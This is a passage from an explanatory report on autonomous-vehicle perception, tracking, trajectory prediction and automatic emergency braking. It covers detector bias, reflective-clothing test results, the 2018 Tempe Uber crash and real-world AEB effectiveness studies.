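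Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be too high for driving. In an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, it flags about 21,000 pixels, as many as a square 145 pixels wide. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) reports that methods that judge each pixel separately produce many false alarms along the edges of ordinary objects.

*Detecting What Matters* proposes labeling objects as harmful or harmless instead of by type. This is more useful for braking decisions, but someone must still decide which training objects are harmful, and a harmless plastic bag can look like a rock. Occupancy networks, described earlier, avoid naming objects, but they may miss a brick 10 cm high because it fills only half the height of a 20 cm voxel.

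### Children, adults and skin tone

Waabi's low scores for children could mean that detectors miss children or only that they label them as adults. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoided this ambiguity in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* by counting a person as missed only if no "person" box matched them. They ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images in which annotators had marked 20,115 pedestrians as children or adults, leaving out anyone who was very small in the image or mostly hidden.

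In the revised version of the study, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average, and every detector did worse on children. At night they missed 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults. Only 591 of the labeled pedestrians are children, and about 70 of those appear at night, so a single detector's night figure for children could easily be off by 10 percentage points, but the night gap of about 25 points between children and adults is too large to be due to chance.

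*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already reported clearly worse results for children than for adults, mostly with methods that researchers have since abandoned. The gap persists in better detectors. Faster R-CNN, among the most accurate of the eight, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, a ratio of one to five. PRNet, the least accurate, missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children.

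Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to size, since children fill fewer pixels and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes. Training data probably contribute too. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) notes that traditional datasets lack age labels and often don't show young pedestrians in varied conditions.

The evidence on skin tone is much less settled. The first version of the study by Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. The revision, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reported miss rates of 29.7% for dark-skinned and 30.2% for light-skinned pedestrians, a difference that was not significant. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points. Only one of the four datasets has skin-tone labels, and it includes 789 dark-skinned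 people.

Other results also conflict. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern reported in 2019 that precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light, according to Khoshkdahan and colleagues. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports better results for darker skin on most measures, but better detection of lighter skin in well-lit scenes. A gap may exist in some datasets and detectors, but the published results don't support a general rule. All of these experiments used research models, and carmakers do not publish such figures for their own models.

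### The reflective-clothing test

Clothing takes up far more of a pedestrian's image than skin does. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, tested how much clothing affects automatic braking at night. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen in darkness.

For *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three model-year 2023 vehicles at 25 mph toward an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Strips in those places help human drivers recognize a walking person. The crosswalk was unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux; federal guidance recommends 20 lux. They made up to three runs for each combination and 167 in all.

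The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. The table shows the Honda's and Mazda's average speed reductions with low beams, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A figure of 0% means that the car did not slow before hitting the dummy.

| Car | Crosswalk lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
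|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed when the dummy wore the strips, even where it had slowed for plain black clothes. The Subaru stopped in time in every run except one with the strips, so the failure is not inevitable. High beams helped both other cars when the dummy wore black.

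Kidd and Spivey could not establish why the strips had this effect. They suggest the braking systems may have registered separate bright segments instead of a complete human shape. Test dummies must meet set requirements for appearance, which may also have encouraged narrow system designs. In IIHS's standard night test, the dummies wore black shirts and blue pants, and the CR-V had earned the second-highest rating, "advanced".

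The experiment covered one example of each of three models, with few runs per condition. It also tested strips on black clothing, whereas road workers wear them on fluorescent orange or yellow. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), AAA, the US motoring organization, tested four newer cars at 25 mph with a dummy in either ordinary clothes or the fluorescent, reflective shirt and pants that road crews wear. In daylight, no car did worse with the safety clothing. The table shows how many of five night runs ended without a collision.

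| Car | Ordinary clothes | High-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 | 5 |

The total number of braking runs rose from 12 to 13 of 20, even though the Honda Accord braked in three runs with ordinary clothes and in none with safety clothes. If clothing made no difference, three braking runs out of ten would all fall in the ordinary-clothes group about one time in twelve, so the Accord's result is weak evidence by itself. It carries more weight because a different Honda did not respond to the reflective jacket and strips in the IIHS test.

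In AAA's 2019 tests, older versions of the same four models avoided no collisions in 16 night runs, so night detection has improved a great deal. The new federal standard for automatic emergency braking includes tests in darkness. Kidd told Streetsblog's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025) that governments should keep advising pedestrians to wear reflective material. The material helps human drivers, who still do most of the braking.

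### Deliberate interference

Reflective strips confuse some detectors by accident, but people can also interfere with detectors on purpose. Researchers have printed patterns that make a network misidentify a road sign, and have used light or radio signals to blind sensors or create false echoes.

Methods of fooling detectors work much less reliably outside the laboratory. Many demonstrations target one known network from a chosen distance and angle. A moving car records a sign from many distances and angles, and may also have a map that stores the sign's position. Anyone interfering with a sensor from a distance has to keep the signal aimed at a moving vehicle. Tests on production cars have had mixed results, and a pattern that fools one model often fails to fool another.

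Cruder methods have worked on public roads. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilized driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. This exploits the vehicle's caution, causing an unnecessary stop rather than a missed detection. Khatab and colleagues also list jamming and falsified signals among the weaknesses of satellite positioning, which is one reason for a vehicle to check its position against other sensors.

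### When several sensors fail together

Fog is not the only condition that weakens both cameras and lidar. Rain and snow do too, according to Khatab and colleagues.

As an invented example, suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear weather and one in five in dense fog, and that 2% of pedestrians appear in such fog. Each detector then misses about one pedestrian in 200 overall. If fog is the only thing linking their failures, both miss the same pedestrian about once in 1,250 cases, nearly always in fog. Multiplying the two average miss rates would give one in 40,000, which understates the risk 32-fold.

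Sensors can also fail together because of the software that combines their data. A fused network learns from one set of labeled scenes, so an object that is rare in the camera data is equally rare in the lidar data. Because radar echoes are too coarse to identify a person reliably, designers may also require the camera to confirm a pedestrian before the car brakes, in which case the whole system misses any pedestrian the camera misses. Two of the three cars in the IIHS test had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that did not respond to the reflective strips had radar.

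### What more data can repair

Adding training images helps most when the missing condition is known and easy to record, such as rain or night driving. It helps less with rare events. An object that turns up once in a million miles would have appeared only about 200 times in Waymo's 200 million miles, in varying light and weather.

Simulated images can supply some of the training examples that real images lack. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines equal numbers of real and simulated images, because simulation can produce hidden pedestrians and low light on demand. The simulator also sets every object's position, so it can label the images accurately without manual work, an advantage that *Enhancing Object Detection Accuracy in Autonomous Vehicles Using Synthetic Data* (2024) emphasizes. But simulated images differ from real ones, which is a distribution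 shift, and designers can only simulate hazards they have thought of. If the test images are partly simulated too, as in the 2026 comparison, a higher score may partly reflect a better fit to the simulator.

A network can learn to flag unknown objects by training on street scenes with items pasted in from ordinary photographs. The 2025 method tested on five benchmarks trains this way, and *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) applies artificial outliers to object detection. Pasted objects often have the wrong lighting and unnaturally sharp edges, so the network may partly learn to recognize these flaws.

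Adaptation adjusts a trained detector to new conditions, often without new labels. One method converts daytime images into artificial night images, and another trains the network to produce similar features for day and night images. Both methods require examples of the new conditions in advance. Retraining can also make the old score threshold unsuitable. Khoshkdahan and colleagues retrained a small YOLOv12 model on pedestrian images, and the increase in miss rate when the left ankle was hidden fell from 32.7 to 20.9 percentage points. At the same threshold of 0.25, however, the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%. When boxes of any score were counted, it fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, so the retrained model found more people but gave many of them lower scores. Engineers would have to choose a new threshold before using the model in a car.

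More data cannot restore what a sensor failed to record. A different sensor may help, such as the thermal camera in *LTV-YOLO*, which detects body heat and needs no light. Driving more slowly also works. If fog limits reliable detection to 30 m on a wet road, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop in time only below about 30 mph. The software must first determine that its detection range has shrunk, which is the purpose of the run-time monitors discussed with safety checks.

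## Tracking road users and predicting where they will go

A person waiting at the curb and a person stepping off it can produce almost the same detection box, but a car should brake only for the second. To tell them apart, software links detections over time into a track, which records one object's positions and speed, and then estimates where that object will be over the next few seconds.

### From detections to tracks

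Most trackers detect objects, predict their movement with a motion model, match new detections to existing tracks, and use rules to start and end tracks. *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (Xu, Hedemalm and colleagues, 2026) describes this design and builds on it.

The motion model is usually a Kalman filter that assumes constant velocity between frames. For position along one line, its two steps are:

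predict: x̂ = x + v·Δt

update: x_new = x̂ + K·(z − x̂), where K = P/(P + R)

Here x is the last estimated position, v the estimated speed, Δt the time between frames and z the detected position. P and R are the variances (squared typical errors) of the prediction and the detection. Suppose a pedestrian is 2.00 m from the curb and walking away from it at 1.4 m/s. After 0.1 seconds the filter predicts 2.14 m, but the detector measures 2.30 m. If the prediction is typically off by 0.1 m and the detector by 0.2 m, then K = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, and the new estimate is 2.17 m. A full filter does the same with matrices and also corrects the velocity.

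Before the update, the tracker decides which detection belongs to which track. It calculates a mismatch score for every pairing, such as the distance between the predicted and detected centers, and then either takes the pairs with the lowest scores in turn or searches for the set of pairs with the lowest total. When two people pass close to each other, the tracker may swap them. This error, called an identity switch, gives each track the other person's history.

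A long history of positions matters because speed is hard to measure from a few frames. If each detected position has a random error of about 0.2 m, two frames 0.1 seconds apart give a speed with a typical error of 2.8 m/s, about twice walking pace. Fitting a line through the positions in 11 frames, which span one second, reduces the error to about 0.2 m/s.

Radar can shorten the wait because it measures speed along its line of sight directly. But it can't measure sideways motion, so it adds little for a pedestrian crossing straight in front of the car. RadarMOT, a tracker built by Xu, Hedemalm and colleagues, feeds radar speeds into the Kalman update and uses radar echoes to maintain tracks when the detector misses an object. They tested it on MAN-TruckScenes, a truck dataset in which half the labeled objects are more than 75 m away. It made 30% fewer identity switches than the same kind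 of tracker without radar. The main tracking score, which penalizes misses, false alarms and identity switches, rose from 26.6 to 33.3 out of 100. RadarMOT still missed about 35% of the labeled objects.

### Confirming and dropping tracks

To limit false alarms, trackers commonly wait for several detections before they confirm a track. Take a rule that needs three detections in five frames. If the detector finds an object in each frame with probability p, the chance of confirming it within the first five frames is:

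10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

A tracker can require detections in at least three of five consecutive frames before it confirms an object. If detections are independent from frame to frame, the tracker confirms an object with a 90% chance of detection per frame 99% of the time, and one with a 50% chance half the time. It confirms a false detection with a 1% chance per frame in about one of every 100,000 five-frame windows. At ten frames a second, confirmation comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first detection, and a car at 45 mph travels 4 m in that time.

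The calculation assumes that detection in each frame is independent, which is often false. Suppose the detector finds nine out of ten pedestrians in every frame but never finds the tenth, who is wearing dark clothes on an unlit street. Its average detection rate is still 90%, but the rule misses 10% of pedestrians instead of 0.9%. False alarms can persist too. For example, a person printed on a billboard may pass the test every time. *The missing link* (2021) distinguishes independent errors from persistent ones by their cause. Interference from rain may disturb each measurement of an oncoming car independently, but a highly reflective car body disturbs all of them.

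The length of a gap in detection therefore matters as well as the average detection rate. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but no rarer above that. Even at low detection rates, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

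Trackers also need a rule for ending tracks. When no detection matches a track, the filter keeps the predicted state, as in *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026), and the uncertainty grows with each frame. A tracker that keeps unmatched tracks too long will include objects that have left the scene, while one that deletes them too early will lose people who are still there. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash.

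### Predicting several futures

Assuming that a road user keeps a constant velocity gives a good forecast for a fraction of a second. Over several seconds, this forecast fails whenever someone turns, stops or sets off, so many systems use a neural network trained on recorded traffic.

*MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) uses inputs typical of the field: the recent positions, velocities, headings and categories of all nearby road users, and a map of lanes and boundaries. For each road user, it predicts six possible paths and a probability for each. It builds each six-second path in four 1.5-second segments, and after each segment it reprocesses the lanes and neighbors around the new position.

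If half the drivers at a junction go straight and half turn right, a network trained to minimize its average error may predict a path between the two, over the corner of the sidewalk. Researchers therefore train most networks to predict several paths, using a winner-takes-all rule that corrects only the path closest to the one the road user took. The other paths receive little guidance, so they may duplicate one another or have unreliable probabilities. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) addresses this by generating the paths in order and rewarding the earliest one that is close enough to the actual path, which pushes later paths toward alternatives.

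Some driving policies skip explicit prediction, but in other systems the planner has to decide how to use all six predicted paths. If it avoids every one, the car drives too cautiously, and if it considers only the most probable, it may miss the one that leads into the lane.

### How accurate predictions are

Average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over the whole forecast, and final displacement error is the distance at the last moment. Researchers usually score only the best of the six predicted paths. On Argoverse 2, a public benchmark with data from six cities, the miss rate is the share of cases in which even that path ends more than 2 m from the actual position.

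The table shows results on the Argoverse 2 test scenes, where networks receive five seconds of history and predict the next six. All the systems are single models, not combinations of several.

| System | Year | Final error, most probable path | Final error, best of six | Miss rate, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 2023 | 4.30 m | 1.29 m | 16% |
| DeMo | 2024 | 3.74 m | 1.17 m | 13% |
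| DONUT | 2025 | 4.06 m | 1.16 m | 14% |
| MoCAR | 2026 | 4.08 m | 1.17 m | 13% |

The accuracy of these systems has barely changed since 2024. The path they rate most probable ends about 4 m from the road user's actual position, more than the width of a typical lane, and a car cannot determine in advance which of the six predicted paths is best.

The probabilities give only limited help in identifying the best path. One variant of the final error adds (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gave to the best path. This adds 0.66 on average for MoCAR, compared with 0.69 if all six paths had equal probability. Some of the six may lie close together, which makes the best one hard to pick out. MoCAR's developers say they evaluated the probabilities only for ranking paths, not for use in planning.

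Shorter forecasts are more accurate, and emergency braking depends mostly on the next two or three seconds. On Argoverse 1, an older benchmark with three-second forecasts, QCNet has a miss rate of 8% when trained on the same benchmark and 19% when trained on Argoverse 2. MoCAR, also trained on Argoverse 2, has a miss rate of 11%. Distribution shift therefore affects prediction as well as detection, although part of the difference is probably due to the shorter history in the older recordings.

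### Turns and interactions

Prediction errors are more frequent in less common maneuvers. On the Argoverse 2 validation scenes, MoCAR's predictions missed 28% of road users whose heading changed by at least 45 degrees and 12% of the others. The turning cases accounted for about an eighth of the total but roughly a quarter of the misses.

Interactions are harder still to predict, because two drivers arriving at a narrow gap may each go first or wait, and a network that predicts them separately can have both going first. Combining six separate paths for each of eight road users gives 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible scenes. *Mode-as-Sequence* instead predicts six whole scenes, each with one path per road user. On Waymo's motion benchmarks, its miss rate was about 12% for single road users and 38% for joint futures of interacting ones. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a joint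 prediction has to be right about all the road users at once. The best earlier method in the comparison missed 42% of the joint futures.

### People hidden from view

Prediction starts from a track, so a person no sensor has detected has no predicted path. Someone who was tracked before disappearing behind an obstacle may still have one. A pedestrian moving at 1.4 m/s takes about 3.6 seconds to walk the length of a 5 m van. A tracker that runs at ten frames a second and drops objects after nine misses would lose that person a quarter of the way along.

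A car can protect people its sensors have not yet seen only through its speed and position. Suppose a van hides a pedestrian until they are 1.5 m from the car's path. At walking pace, they reach the path 1.07 seconds later. With the earlier assumptions of a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car is sure to either stop short or pass first only if it is traveling at 8 m/s (18 mph) or less, ignoring its length. Moving the car 1 m farther from the van raises that limit to about 40 mph. But for a child running at 3 m/s, the limit is only about 10 mph even with the wider gap.

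Some planners apply this reasoning by placing an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of each hidden area. This avoids having to predict what a particular person will do, but it requires assuming how fast the imaginary pedestrian might move. Assuming a running child behind every parked vehicle would force a car to drive very slowly on many city streets.

### People who react to the car

A driver who sees a car edging into the lane may brake, speed up or change lanes, so the right prediction of that driver's response depends on what the car does next. Recorded traffic shows only how people responded to the vehicle that made the recording. If the planner predicts that an approaching driver will yield, the car may pull out.

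Common tests can hide this problem. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) uses a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what happens next, but they change only the car's own motion, and other road users follow their recorded paths. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the original car did, a vehicle behind may drive into it where a real driver would have slowed.

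As Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, counting collisions in real traffic doesn't distinguish paths with a wide margin from paths that avoid contact only because other road users respond favorably.

### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system under development and a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds before the crash from the car's recorded data.

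| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
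| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar first detected the woman from about 350 feet (107 m). The car was traveling at 44 mph and, with a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², needed about 38 m to stop. Detection came early enough, so the failure was in tracking and prediction.

Uber's software gave each class of object a typical goal. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its tracking history. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software never kept enough of her movement history to predict her path. Classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because the software did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It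 could predict such a crossing only from observed speed, and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing midblock.

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. To limit unnecessary hard braking after false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second pause in emergencies that required braking harder than 7 m/s². After the pause, the software was designed to apply maximum braking only if that could still prevent the crash. Maximum braking could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software detected the imminent collision, and the brakes had responded instantly, it would have hit her at under 20 mph.

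Neither the operator nor Volvo's automatic braking acted as a backup. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked down about six seconds before impact and didn't look up until one second before. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking for automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other.

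### What later designs changed

Uber changed its software to keep all of an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and to include crossing midblock among a pedestrian's possible goals. It also removed the one-second pause and kept Volvo's braking system active. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash data through a September 2018 version of the software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual crossings.

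Recent research systems depend less on how a road user is classified. RadarMOT scores possible matches between detections and tracks by position and speed, without using class. Networks such as MoCAR take class as one input alongside past movement, and predict several possible futures instead of assigning one goal to each class.

Trajectory predictors such as QCNet depend on an unbroken history of each road user's positions, which benchmarks such as Argoverse 2 supply. In *HiMAP*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran QCNet without the identities that link a road user's past positions, and its miss rate rose from 16% to 52%. Retraining part of the network on incomplete histories brought the rate down to 21%.

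HiMAP does not need tracked identities. It marks the detections from each past frame on a map of the lanes, then works backward through those maps from a road user's current position to reconstruct the likely route. Its miss rate was 17%, almost as good as QCNet's with perfect tracks. QCNet needs 13 or 14 frames of restored tracking to become more accurate than HiMAP, and vehicles in the test scenes travel 10.7 m on average in that time. HiMAP is therefore proposed as a fallback for the moments after a track breaks.

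## Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) leaves the driving to a person and brakes only in the last second or two before a likely crash. Its designers have to decide how high the software's estimate of the crash risk must be before it brakes, and how long it should wait for the driver to act.

### One braking event

Suppose a driver is looking at a phone while their car travels at 34 mph (15 m/s) toward a stationary car. The thresholds in this example are invented, but the sequence is typical.

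| Stage | Gap | Speed | Time to collision | Deceleration needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 36 m | 15 m/s | 2.4 s | 3.1 m/s² |
| Partial braking | 24 m | 15 m/s | 1.6 s | 4.7 m/s² |
| Full braking | 16.9 m | 13.5 m/s | 1.25 s | 5.4 m/s² |
| Stopped | 3.9 m | 0 | | |

The warning, usually a sound and a dashboard light, gives the driver 0.8 seconds to react. The system then brakes at 3 m/s² for half a second. This barely slows the car, but it starts building pressure in the brakes, and the jolt may make the driver look up. Full braking at 7 m/s² then stops the car in 13 m. If the brakes need another 0.2 seconds to reach full force, the final gap shrinks from 3.9 m to 2.3 m.

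If the driver brakes too gently, a related function called dynamic brake support adds the missing force. Pressing the accelerator hard or steering sharply usually cancels automatic braking, since the driver may have seen a way out that the software has not accounted for.

### Trigger rules

The simplest trigger is a threshold on time to collision (TTC). Another is a threshold on the deceleration the car would need to avoid contact, which depends on the gap d and the closing speed Δv:

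a = Δv²/(2d) = Δv/(2·TTC)

The two rules behave differently as speed rises. With 1.5 seconds left before a collision, a car closing at 10 m/s needs only moderate braking of 3.3 m/s², but one closing at 30 m/s needs 10 m/s², more than most cars can achieve on a dry road. A fixed threshold of 1.5 seconds is therefore early in town and too late on a highway.

Time to collision also reacts slowly when the lead vehicle starts to brake. At that moment both vehicles have the same speed, so the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite. Adding the lead vehicle's deceleration to the formula corrects this while that vehicle is still moving.

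For a pedestrian, the software must also check whether the car and the person will be in the same place at the same time. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s towards the path of a car 1.8 m wide, starting 2 m away from it, enters the path after 1.4 seconds and leaves it after 2.7. A car that arrives in 2 seconds hits them, while one that arrives in 1 second passes in front of them.

Under the US standard for AEB, carmakers can choose when and how hard a car brakes, as long as it does not touch the test target, as NHTSA (2024) explained in its reply to carmakers' objections. In NHTSA tests of three vehicles at up to 25 mph, the time to collision at which the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds, or 1.7 m at 25 mph.

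### Learned risk scores

The trigger formulas use one predicted path for each road user. A learned risk score estimates the probability of a collision from many inputs, such as tracks, predicted paths, road layout and the driver's pedal and steering movements. If a network predicts six paths for a pedestrian, and the two that put the pedestrian in the lane when the car arrives have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.3.

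The designer then has to choose the score at which the car brakes. If M is the cost of a missed collision and F the cost of braking for nothing, braking is the better choice when p·M is greater than (1 − p)·F, which gives:

p > F/(F + M)

If a missed collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. A needless stop is more dangerous on a highway than on a side street, so the threshold should rise with speed.

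The calculation works only if the probabilities are accurate, and the tests of MoCAR, the path predictor described earlier, checked only how well its probabilities rank paths. Engineers can also check a deceleration formula for every speed and distance, which they cannot do for a large network. One compromise is to use the network to identify what is in the car's path and a fixed formula to decide whether to brake. Carmakers rarely publish their trigger logic, so it is hard to know how far learned scores have replaced fixed thresholds in cars on sale.

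### Why designers hold back the brakes

At high speed, as shown earlier, a car must start braking to stop in time for an obstacle while its driver could still steer around it. This overlap lasts about a second at 70 mph. If an attentive driver is about to change lanes during that time, automatic braking would be a false alarm. Some systems therefore brake late or only partially at highway speed, which reduces the force of a crash without preventing it.

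Needless braking also risks a rear-end collision. If both cars are travelling at 70 mph and the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, that driver needs a gap of at least 47 m to avoid hitting the car in front. Many drivers follow more closely than that.

Radar has difficulty distinguishing a stopped truck from signs, bridges and manhole covers, because they all approach at the car's own speed. To limit false alarms, designers of older radar-based systems often made them ignore stationary objects at highway speed or required a camera to confirm them. The one-second pause that Uber programmed into its test cars before the Tempe crash was also meant to limit false alarms.

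Even a very low rate of false alarms produces a large number across a country. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so if every vehicle had the system, one false alarm per 100,000 miles would mean about 30 million a year. A person driving 13,500 miles a year would experience one about every seven years.

For comparison, US police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule that created the US standard. A system that halved that number would prevent about 1.1 million crashes a year. If more than about one in 27 of the false alarms led to a crash, the system would cause more crashes than it prevented. If one in 1,000 did, the false alarms would cause 30,000 crashes a year, about 3% of the number prevented.

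### Phantom braking

Drivers call sudden braking with no visible cause "phantom braking". In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints. It also began investigating about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints.

These figures work out to roughly one complaint per 1,200 Teslas and one per 6,100 Hondas, but they don't show that Teslas brake needlessly five times as often. Most drivers never file a complaint, and publicity encourages others to. The Tesla complaints also concerned braking while driver assistance was controlling the car's speed. That software routinely brakes to keep a distance from other traffic, so it has more opportunities to brake wrongly than an emergency system does.

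Good public data on false alarms are still scarce. When NHTSA proposed delaying the US standard in November 2026, it asked carmakers and the public for figures on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

### Rear-end crashes

The largest US evidence on AEB comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with 21.2 million crash reports from 16 states. Crash reports do not show how far each car had been driven, so PARTS compared two kinds of crash:

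effectiveness = 1 − (S₁/C₁)/(S₀/C₀)

S is the number of crashes in which a car struck another from behind, and C is the number in which another vehicle struck it from behind. The subscript 1 means cars with AEB, and 0 means cars without it. A car's own AEB should have little effect on how often others hit it, so C is a proxy for how much the cars were driven. PARTS also adjusted for differences in drivers, roads and vehicles.

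Automatic emergency braking reduced rear-end striking crashes by 49% (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%). The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. It may be larger for serious crashes. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found a 55% reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

The crash-based method may overstate the benefit of AEB, because C₁ rises if AEB makes cars stop abruptly and other vehicles then hit them. A separate estimate based on the distance each vehicle traveled avoids this problem. It gave a reduction of 50%, against 48% with the crash-based method, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. The bias is therefore probably small. IIHS had also estimated a 50% reduction in 2020.

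AEB was about 4% less effective for each additional 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight. It was also less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck. Vehicle models that failed NHTSA's track tests prevented fewer crashes on the road, which is some evidence that the tests are useful.

In a further study of 495,253 rear-end striking crashes, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with AEB made up an unusually large share of crashes involving older drivers, curves and wintry roads. AEB may work less well in these conditions, but the study did not measure effectiveness directly. None of the PARTS studies could determine whether a driver had switched a system off, so they measure the effect of buying a car with AEB, which may be smaller than the effect of using it.

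### Pedestrian crashes by day and night

Pedestrian braking has a much smaller measured effect. PARTS estimated in its January 2025 study that it reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9%, with a confidence interval of 3% to 14%. The raw counts suggest a larger benefit:

| Cars | Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others | Crashes in which another vehicle struck the car from behind |
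|---|---|---|
| With pedestrian braking | 4,168 | 290,485 |
| Without pedestrian braking | 12,883 | 660,072 |

Dividing the first column by the second gives a reduction of 26%. That apparent benefit shrank by almost two-thirds once PARTS adjusted for other differences between the cars, their drivers and the roads.

In 2022, IIHS estimated that automatic emergency braking reduced pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. It counted only pedestrians, whereas PARTS also counted cyclists and scooter riders, whom some of the systems were not built to detect. That may explain part of the gap between the two estimates, as may differences in the vehicles and statistical adjustments. The true benefit for pedestrians is uncertain, but both estimates are well below the benefit for rear-end crashes.

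Most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, whereas about half of fatal rear-end crashes happen in daylight, according to NHTSA's 2024 rule. IIHS found no evidence that pedestrian braking reduced crashes on dark roads without street lighting, a result that Streetsblog USA (2022) used to argue for better lighting. PARTS found no difference between light and dark conditions, but its study included only 4,168 crashes among equipped cars and could have missed a real difference.

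### Whole-vehicle tests in the dark

Track tests, unlike crash records, can isolate the effect of darkness. In its first ratings of nighttime pedestrian braking, IIHS gave its top score to only four models: the Ford Mustang Mach-E, Nissan Pathfinder, Toyota Camry and Toyota Highlander. Seven others earned the middle rating, and the rest earned the lowest rating or no credit, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Reports Pedestrian Detection Tech Rarely Works After Dark*.

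Those ratings date from 2022, and in the tests described earlier, AAA found much better night performance in 2025 than in 2019. AAA's Greg Brannon told Streetsblog USA (2025) that carmakers had become better at passing the standard tests but that their systems performed worse outside them. The sharp effect of reflective strips on two of the cars IIHS tested is consistent with this.

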